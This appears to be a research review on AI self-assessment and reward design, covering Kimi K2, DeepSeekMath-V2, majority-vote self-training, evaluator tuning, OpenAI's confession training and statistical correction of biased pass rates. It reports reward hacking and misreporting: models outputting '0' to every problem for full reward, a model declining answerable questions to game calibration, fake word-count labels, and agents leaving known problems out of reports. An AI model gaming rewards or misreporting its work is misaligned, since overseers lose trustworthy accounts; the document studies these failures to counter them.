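Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used self-assessment on a much larger scale to train Kimi K2 in 2025. For open-ended requests such as creative writing, the model wrote several responses and then compared them in pairs. It judged them on clarity, conversational quality and objectivity, and on criteria that people had written for particular kinds of request.

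Two further rules were meant to prevent reward hacking. A response couldn't open by praising the user or the question, and it couldn't explain why it was a good response. Without these rules, a model that grades its own work could learn to raise its scores by adding praise for the response to the response itself.

Moonshot based the critic's scores partly on outside information. The critic started from preference datasets, and people wrote some of its criteria. During training, Moonshot also kept updating the critic with results from tasks that have definite answers, such as mathematics and code. The idea was that keeping the critic accurate on these tasks would also keep it accurate on essays.

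That may not follow, because Norman and colleagues found that a judge can be good at one kind of grading and poor at the other. Kimi K2 ranked as the best open model in a public vote by users in July 2025, but we can't tell from that result how much self-critique contributed, because it reflects all of the model's training.

The criteria also penalized disclaimers and hedging and favoured direct answers. Moonshot acknowledged that this could teach the model to sound more certain than it should. That habit is unhelpful in an agent that has to report how good its work is.

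### A prover that earns reward for grading itself accurately

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check directly, and made accurate self-assessment part of the reward. Before this training, a model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

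Shao and colleagues first trained a separate verifier, a language model that scores proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs. But it could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the problems it reported were real. Using that model's verdicts in the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the checking model itself.

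The prover then wrote a proof, an analysis of the proof and a score for it. Provided that the response followed the required format, its reward was:

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's own score, and m is the quality of the prover's analysis, from 0 to 1. The table gives the highest possible reward in each case, when m is 1.

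| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it admits the proof is worthless, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. A correct proof always gets at least 0.76, so the prover can't do well by writing bad proofs and honestly criticizing them. Its best strategy is to find and fix the flaws before answering.

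After training, the prover attempted each of a set of Olympiad problems 32 times, and the proofs it scored highest were considerably better than its average attempt. The verifier graded these proofs, so the result partly measures whether the prover had learned the verifier's standard. Mathematicians graded the proofs from the final competition tests and judged that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. On problems it hadn't fully solved, the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

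In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the mathematicians, which made the link to human judgement less direct. The procedure had the verifier analyse each new proof many times, and accepted a low score only if repeated checks confirmed the reported flaws. Shao and colleagues found that the resulting scores agreed well with experts' judgements. The procedure still relied on models that had learned from expert scores, and any type of error those models consistently missed would have passed as correct.

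### Rubrics based on a document

*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes POP, a method that ties a model's scores for its own answers to an outside text. The model reads a document, such as a medical article, and writes a question based on it. It then answers the question up to 32 times without seeing the document. When it writes the grading rubric, it can reread the document and copy facts from it as the expected answers. This makes grading easier than answering, because the grader has information that the model lacked when it answered.

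The model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and DPO training uses only the best and worst answers to each question. The original model does all the grading with fixed weights, so its grading can't become more lenient during training.

Huang and colleagues tested POP on two versions of Qwen2.5 7B. Test scores rose by 0.8 to 4.9 points on health questions, creative writing and following instructions. The self-assigned scores were inflated, averaging 1.23, while a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the same answers an average of 0.95 on the same rubrics. The resulting ranking was also poor, with a correlation of only 0.34 with GPT-4o-mini's. But GPT-4o-mini judged the model's top-ranked answer to be at least as good as its bottom-ranked one in 85% of cases. The figure was 79% with rubrics that medical experts had written for a different set of questions.

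Without the document, the model still put the best and worst answers in an acceptable order 82% of the time, and the trained model's score on health questions fell by less than the uncertainty in the measurement. Using only the best and worst answers may have done more than the document to keep the training signal accurate. Results were worse when Huang and colleagues instead trained on random pairs of better- and worse-scoring answers. They ran the loop only once, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the gains would last over many rounds.

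### When agreement is the reward

A model can also reward itself without a rubric. It answers a question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches it and 0 to the rest. This works at first because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 attempts per problem. The model's accuracy on new competition problems peaked at about double its level before training. With two of the three training sets, this peak matched the results of training on the true answers.

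On the third and hardest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. If all 32 attempts at a problem give the same answer, all 32 earn the full reward, so the model could earn it without trying to solve the problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. After 846 steps, the model correctly worked out in its reasoning how much sugar a solution needs (68.4 grams) and the top speed of a wheel (τ₀/k), but then gave "0" as its final answer to both questions and received full reward.

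When attempts are rewarded for matching the most common answer, some rewards can still be right even if that answer is wrong. Suppose that 12 of 32 attempts give the same wrong answer, 4 are right, and the other 16 are wrong in various ways. The 12 are wrongly rewarded and the 4 wrongly get nothing, but the other 16 correctly get nothing, so half of the rewards are right. If 30 attempts agree on the wrong answer, at most 2 of the 32 rewards can be right.

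*From the Inside Out* (2026) measured this growing agreement in Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement among its answers rose much faster when the reward was based on the majority answer than when it was based on the correct answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, for a simplified version of majority-based training, that the probability of the answer the model already finds most likely approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

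Researchers still disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is an open question when training without labels works, and examines whether the errors across a batch of questions have something in common. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions may largely cancel out, but a shared error, such as a preference for answering "0", would build up.

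Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse. The first was to stop training when performance peaked, which they detected using true answers to just 1% of the problems. The second was to take the majority answers from the original model once and keep them fixed, which made training stable and worked about as well as stopping early. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, where the majority is more likely to be right. This required no true answers, because they could identify the easy problems by how often the model's answers agreed with each other.

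### What the successful designs have in common

Each design that did more than stop early to avoid collapse based its scores partly on something that training could not change. SERA used verified outcomes, DeepSeekMath-V2 used mathematicians' scores, Kimi K2 used tasks with known answers, and POP used documents and a fixed grader. Yuan and colleagues' judge changed from round to round, but it had learned from human rankings and went through only two rounds of self-training.

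An unchanged copy of the model may work well enough as the judge for a while. Tan and colleagues, whose agents learned from a single comment, still got most of their improvement when an unchanged copy wrote the rubrics from the task alone. Such a copy can't become more lenient, but it keeps all its original mistakes, which the model in training can learn to exploit. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore recommends combining a model's own critiques with outside validation where possible, or with critiques from different models.

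A model scored against the true answers can still game its reward if it can choose which of its answers count. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small model earned reward for stating its confidence accurately, as measured against the true answers. It learned to decline questions where it could have made an educated guess, which made the answers it did give more likely to be right.

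An outside check also protects only the qualities it covers. If a developer trained the charity's agent on many rent reports and checked every figure against its source, the figures would probably become more accurate. But if the agent scored its own explanations of the rents, training could still make those explanations more persuasive without making them more correct.

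## How can a self-assessment be improved or corrected?

If the housing charity doesn't trust the agent's score of 8, it can change how the agent arrives at the score, or keep the score and estimate how far off it is likely to be. Some easy changes have each helped in at least one experiment: rating the work in a fresh context, comparing drafts one quality at a time, telling the reviewer to look for bugs, and settling the rubric before the work starts. Other changes require somebody to compare the judge's verdicts with their own.

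### Tuning a separate evaluator

In Anthropic's 2026 account of long-running coding agents, the engineer Rajasekaran describes making such comparisons over several rounds. A separate evaluator was too lenient at first, like the agents that praised their own mediocre designs. But Rajasekaran found it far easier to make it sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

For web pages, Rajasekaran wrote four criteria:

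- Design quality: the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
- Originality: a human designer would recognise deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components failed, as did purple gradients over white cards, a common sign of AI design.
- Craft: the spacing, contrast and other technical basics are sound.
- Functionality: users can find the main actions and complete their tasks.

The first two counted for more, because Claude already did well on the others. Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator examples with detailed score breakdowns, which brought its scores closer to the engineer's preferences and reduced how much the scores drifted between rounds. The evaluator tried out each page in a browser before scoring it, and the other agent then revised the page, usually over 5 to 15 rounds.

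Both agents had the criteria, and the wording affected the designs. Phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality" made the pages look more alike. Even before the evaluator had seen them, the first drafts were better than pages made without criteria, so some of the improvement came from telling the agent what to aim for. Scores generally rose from round to round, but Rajasekaran often preferred a middle version to the last one.

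For whole applications, the two agents agreed in writing what "done" would mean for each stage, and how to test it, before any coding began. One stage of a game-making app had 27 criteria. At first the evaluator found real problems, decided they weren't serious and approved the work anyway. Rajasekaran searched its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds its grading was reasonable, though it still missed small layout problems and bugs in less prominent features.

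A single agent produced a game that didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a playable one, at more than 20 times the cost. This comparison is one engineer's experience, not a controlled trial. Besides the evaluator, the full system had a planning agent, a much longer specification and a much larger budget, so the evaluator may account for only part of the improvement.

The evaluator also mattered less when Rajasekaran switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. It became an unnecessary expense on tasks the new model did reliably alone, but it still helped with parts of the work at the limit of the model's ability. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, so that limit has probably moved again.

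### Checking the judge against several people

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) tuned a judge of coding work against scores set by several people, whereas Rajasekaran's evaluator had to match only one person's taste. Two people independently scored each piece of work from 0 to 2 on 11 qualities and wrote down their reasons. A third person read both sets of scores, examined the work and decided the final score.

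The researchers first revised the scoring guidance until people using it agreed with one another. They then gave the guidance to the judge, but its scores still didn't match people's closely enough. Over several more rounds, they spelled out what evidence each score required, without changing the qualities, the weights or the human scores. After this, the judge agreed with people on several qualities about as well as people agreed with each other.

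The order of these steps matters because a judge can't learn a standard that people haven't settled. The choice of examples for the final test matters too, since a judge will usually look better on the examples that guided its tuning than on new ones.

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) shows how closely a separate judge with a fixed rubric can match experts. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored individual steps of agents' work on four qualities: pursuing the right goal, efficiency, use of information and checking of results. Experts wrote the rubrics for 40 of the 320 tasks. Opus 4.8 wrote the rest on the same pattern, and people reviewed them. The rubrics were very specific. In a task about reconciling sales records, for example, an agent could earn top marks for checking results by confirming that the matched records and the exceptions added up to the total number of transactions.

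To validate the judge, three experts scored 50 steps from 25 tasks on all four qualities. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the experts' average and a kappa of 0.85, close to the kappa of 0.87 among the experts. Agreement was highest on whether the agent was pursuing the right goal (0.92) and lowest on whether it had checked its results (0.89).

These figures are far better than most figures for open-ended work, but the judge had an easier task. It scored one step at a time, using a rubric whose author had seen a reference solution. The rent report has no reference solution. The 200 scores also amount to fewer than 200 independent tests, because a judge that misunderstands a step may get all four scores for that step wrong.

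Opus 4.8, the judge, was also one of the agents in the benchmark. Wu and colleagues broke down its agreement with experts by quality, not by which model did the work, so the figures can't show whether it graded its own work more generously. When three other models graded the same runs, the four judges' scores correlated at 0.81 on average. That makes a strong bias peculiar to Opus 4.8 less likely, though all four could share a bias.

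A judge that agrees with people about existing work can still measure improvement poorly. Shi and colleagues turned their judge's criticisms into instructions for revision, and scores rose by 10 percentage points on average across 19 combinations of models and coding tools. But the same judge scored the work before and after revision, using the same rubric, so some of the gain could come from fixing whatever this judge penalizes, including things users wouldn't notice. People could test this by scoring both versions without knowing which was the revision.

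### Rewarding an honest account

Better judging doesn't help when an agent recognises a problem and leaves it out of its report, as Owen and Bye's research agents did with their repeated training runs. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method aimed at this problem. After a model has answered a request, a further message asks it for a "confession", in which it:

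1. lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed
2. reports whether the answer followed each one, with evidence
3. describes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. It checks whether the list is complete, the report is accurate and the model has mentioned its uncertainties. The confession's score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test loses no reward by admitting it, and its confession scores higher than if it had hidden the cheating.

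In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but didn't get the counts right, which could fool a careless grader. In its confession, it listed the word counts as an instruction it hadn't followed.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it broke no instruction. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of all cases, and 44% if it broke them in only 10%.

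OpenAI also tested a grader that is easy to fool, using a weaker model to reward both the answers and the confessions. During training, the answers scored higher with the weak grader but lower with a stronger one. The confessions still became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that giving a true account with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent false one.

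Almost all the missing confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. Confessions can therefore make an agent's reports more candid without improving its judgement. An agent trained this way might tell the charity that it never opened the city's housing statistics, but it probably wouldn't report that its explanation of the rents is wrong, because it has no sign of the error. The experiments were also small, and OpenAI describes them as a proof of concept.

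### Correcting a pass rate

When the scores are biased and nobody can fix the judge, a developer may still be able to correct the total. Suppose the charity's agent writes 1,000 rent reports, marks each one good or bad, and passes 740 as good. A housing economist has already read 200 older reports by the same agent and judged 100 good and 100 bad. The agent had passed 95 of the good ones and 60 of the bad ones.

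Let q be the unknown share of good reports among the new ones. If the agent still passes 95% of good reports and 60% of bad ones, its overall pass rate should be:

0.74 = 0.95 × q + 0.60 × (1 − q)

More generally, if p is the overall pass rate, s the pass rate for good work and f the pass rate for bad work, then p = s × q + f × (1 − q). Solving for q gives:

q = (p − f) / (s − f) = (0.74 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.40

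Only 40% of the new reports are good, although the agent passed 74%. The expected numbers confirm the result:

| | Agent passes | Agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reports | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Bad reports | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify the bad reports among the 740 that the agent passed, of which only 51% are good.

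The estimate becomes less stable as the pass rates for good and bad reports get closer, because the formula divides by the difference between them. With a difference of 0.35, an error of one percentage point in the overall pass rate changes the estimate by about 3 points. If the agent passed 85% of bad reports, the difference would be 0.10, and the same error would change the estimate by 10 points. An overall pass rate of 89% would then give an estimate that 40% of the reports are good, while 91% would give 60%, and 84% would give −10%, which is impossible. If the agent passed good and bad reports equally often, the overall pass rate would not depend on how many were good, and the formula would divide by zero.

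The economist's 200 reports are also only a sample, so the rates of 95% and 60% are uncertain. With N new reports and n checked reports of each kind, the approximate standard error of the estimate is:

SE = √[p(1 − p)/N + q² × s(1 − s)/n + (1 − q)² × f(1 − f)/n] / (s − f)

The table applies this to 1,000 new reports and 100 checked reports of each kind. In every case, the true share of good reports is 40%, and the agent passes 95% of the good ones.

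| Pass rate for bad reports | Overall pass rate | Standard error | 95% interval for the share of good reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 5 points | 30% to 50% |
| 60% | 74% | 10 points | 21% to 59% |
| 75% | 83% | 15 points | 11% to 69% |
| 85% | 89% | 25 points | −9% to 89% |

The economist could do better by reading 200 randomly chosen new reports and counting the good ones. That would give an interval of roughly 33% to 47% without using the agent's verdicts. The correction saves work only if the developer can reuse the same 200 checks for many later batches, which requires the two pass rates to stay the same.

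The rates at which an agent passes good and bad reports may change even if the model doesn't, because the rate for bad reports is an average over different kinds of fault. Suppose an agent passed 95% of good reports and 60% of bad ones. Perhaps a third of the bad reports had obvious faults, and the agent passed 20% of those, while the rest had subtle faults, and it passed 80%. If the next batch is still 40% good but all its faults are subtle, the agent passes 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80% = 86% of it. A correction based on the old rates estimates the share of good reports as (0.86 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or 74%. The developer would conclude that the share had nearly doubled, when it hadn't changed.

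Both rates can change when the judging model is replaced or when it judges a different model's work. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, for example, the GPT models judged their own code less strictly than other models' code. Rates measured on one model's work therefore can't safely be used to correct judgments of another's.

### Published figures based on models' ratings

Some widely quoted statistics about AI raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, which judged who led a piece of work rather than how good it was. A model could still overrate its own part in a project, much as it overrates its own essay.

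The answer also depends on what counts as leading. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts the verb in quotation marks. People supervised the work, so readers need to know how much a person could contribute before the rating changed.

Applying the correction formula to invented error rates shows how much those rates could matter. If the ratings credited Claude with 90% of the work it led and 10% of the rest, the true share would be (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 20%. If they credited it with 20% of the rest instead, the true share would be about 9%. But if they credited it with only 70% of the work it led and 5% of the rest, the true share would be 32%. The 26% estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

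If the ratings attributed less than 1% of all the work to Claude in February, they can't have wrongly attributed much more than 1% of other people's work to it that month. If that error rate had held until August, Claude's true share then would have been at least 25%. But Claude was probably sharing many more projects with people by August, which would create more borderline cases, and a newer rating model might rate those differently. The rise in Claude's share is therefore more credible than the exact August figure.

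Anthropic said it planned to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measures such as this one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how an independent evaluator had also worked inside the company from August to October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. This neither confirms nor contradicts the 26%, because it concerns the pace of research rather than the share of work that Claude led. Outsiders also can't fully retrace METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

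People could check the models' ratings directly by classifying a random sample of the same work without seeing those ratings. Their answers would also need careful interpretation. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size, its framing and how finely it divided the questions. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

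For its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymised conversations to measure, among other things, how complex people's tasks were and how often Claude succeeded at them. If Claude overrated its legal advice more than its code, the report would make Claude look more useful to lawyers, relative to programmers, than it was.

### A check before any human scores exist

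A team with a new tool may have no human scores to use for a correction. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative-Evaluative Agreement*, propose a check for this situation. A model produces work at a requested level of quality, and the same model then scores the work in a separate call. If x is the requested level and r is the work, the scores should come back to x on average:

E[score(r) | r ~ generate(x)] ≈ x

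Lee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Python programming exercises. They invented 150 students, each with a level between 0 and 1 for 24 skills. The model wrote code as each student might, including deliberate mistakes, and then graded it with a rubric. Over 7,788 comparisons, the scores correlated with the requested levels at 0.70 and were 0.06 too high on average. When the researchers divided the scale into eight levels, the model's scores matched the requested level only 35% of the time.

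The results varied greatly by skill:

| Skill | Correlation | Score minus requested level |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a value before storing it | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| Sharing a variable across a class of objects | 0.83 | +0.26 |
| Defining a subclass | 0.47 | +0.25 |
| Replacing an inherited method | 0.06 | +0.19 |
| Making one call work on different types of object | −0.03 | −0.07 |

Agreement was strong for skills that leave obvious evidence in the code and almost absent for skills that depend on a design decision. Lee and colleagues suggest using scores for detailed reports only when the correlation is above 0.7, and for yes-or-no decisions only when it is above 0.4. Scores can be inflated even when the correlation is high, as the second row of the table shows.

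The bias also differed between two models from the same developer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave scores 0.31 too high on average. It would have placed 88% of the students in the advanced group, compared with 24% for Sonnet. A correction based on either model would have failed badly on the other.

A poor result could come from either the writing or the grading. When the model had to write code that entirely lacked a skill, it later gave that code an average score of 0.20 for the skill. The grading may have been generous, or the model may have failed to write code that lacked the skill. Lee and colleagues think self-preference contributed to the inflation, but they didn't have another model grade the same code, so their experiment can't confirm it. People would need to score the code to separate the two causes.

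A good result isn't enough either, because the model may have the same misconception when it writes and when it grades. Suppose the charity's agent has never learned that a rent report should adjust for inflation. Its "excellent" reports would all use unadjusted rents, and it would score them as excellent. The check would show perfect agreement, even though an economist would reject every report. Lee and colleagues consider an identical misconception unlikely, since writing and grading use different prompts. But Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests rarely caught the agents' misunderstandings, which suggests that such overlap is common.

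Deliberate faults also differ from real ones. An agent that leaves wages out of a report on purpose already knows that they belong there. A check that uses deliberate faults can't cover the faults that the agent doesn't know about, which are the ones its own review is most likely to miss.

Before paying an economist to validate an agent's scores for rent reports, a developer could run a cheap check to rule out a bad scale. The developer could ask the agent to write reports that deserve a 3, a 6 and a 9, then have it score them in fresh contexts. If it gave all three an 8, there would be little point in paying the economist. If it gave them a 3, a 6 and a 9, the economist would still have to read some real reports to validate the scores.

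Lee and colleagues recommend a pilot with 10 to 20 real students before anyone relies on such a system. A pilot of that size can reveal gross inflation but can't support a precise correction. If the agent passes 6 of 10 bad pieces, the standard error of that 60% is about 15 percentage points. GenEval, a project listed in the European Union's research database CORDIS, plans to predict without any human judgements when a model will be a reliable evaluator.

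### What to disclose with a self-assigned score

Anyone who publishes a score that a model gave its own work should provide enough detail for a reader to repeat the scoring and estimate the error:

- The exact model and settings, the full prompt, and the rubric, including who wrote it and whether they had already seen the work.
- Whether the model scored the work in the same conversation or a fresh one, and what files or tools it could use.
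- How many pieces of work there were, including failed and discarded attempts, and whether anyone selected the best ones.
- The spread of the scores, and how much they changed when the model scored the same work again.
- How many pieces people checked, how those pieces were chosen, whether the people saw the model's scores, and how well they agreed with one another.
- The pass rates for good and bad work separately, with their uncertainty, and the model version and kind of work they apply to.
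- Whether the same scores also served as training rewards or as feedback for revising the work.
- Who could remove or edit the results before publication.

Some studies already provide much of this. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) tested four models as judges of simulated counselling sessions, and it includes the judges' settings, rubrics and complete prompts. Each judge scored every transcript three times, and the supplementary material gives the differences from an expert panel's scores for each transcript. METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment, and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

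The agent scored its 1,000 rent reports in fresh contexts and passed 74% of them. An economist had judged 200 older reports by the same model, and the agent had passed 95 of the 100 she considered good and 60 of the 100 she considered bad. If those rates still hold, about 40% of the new reports are good, with a 95% interval of 21% to 59%.
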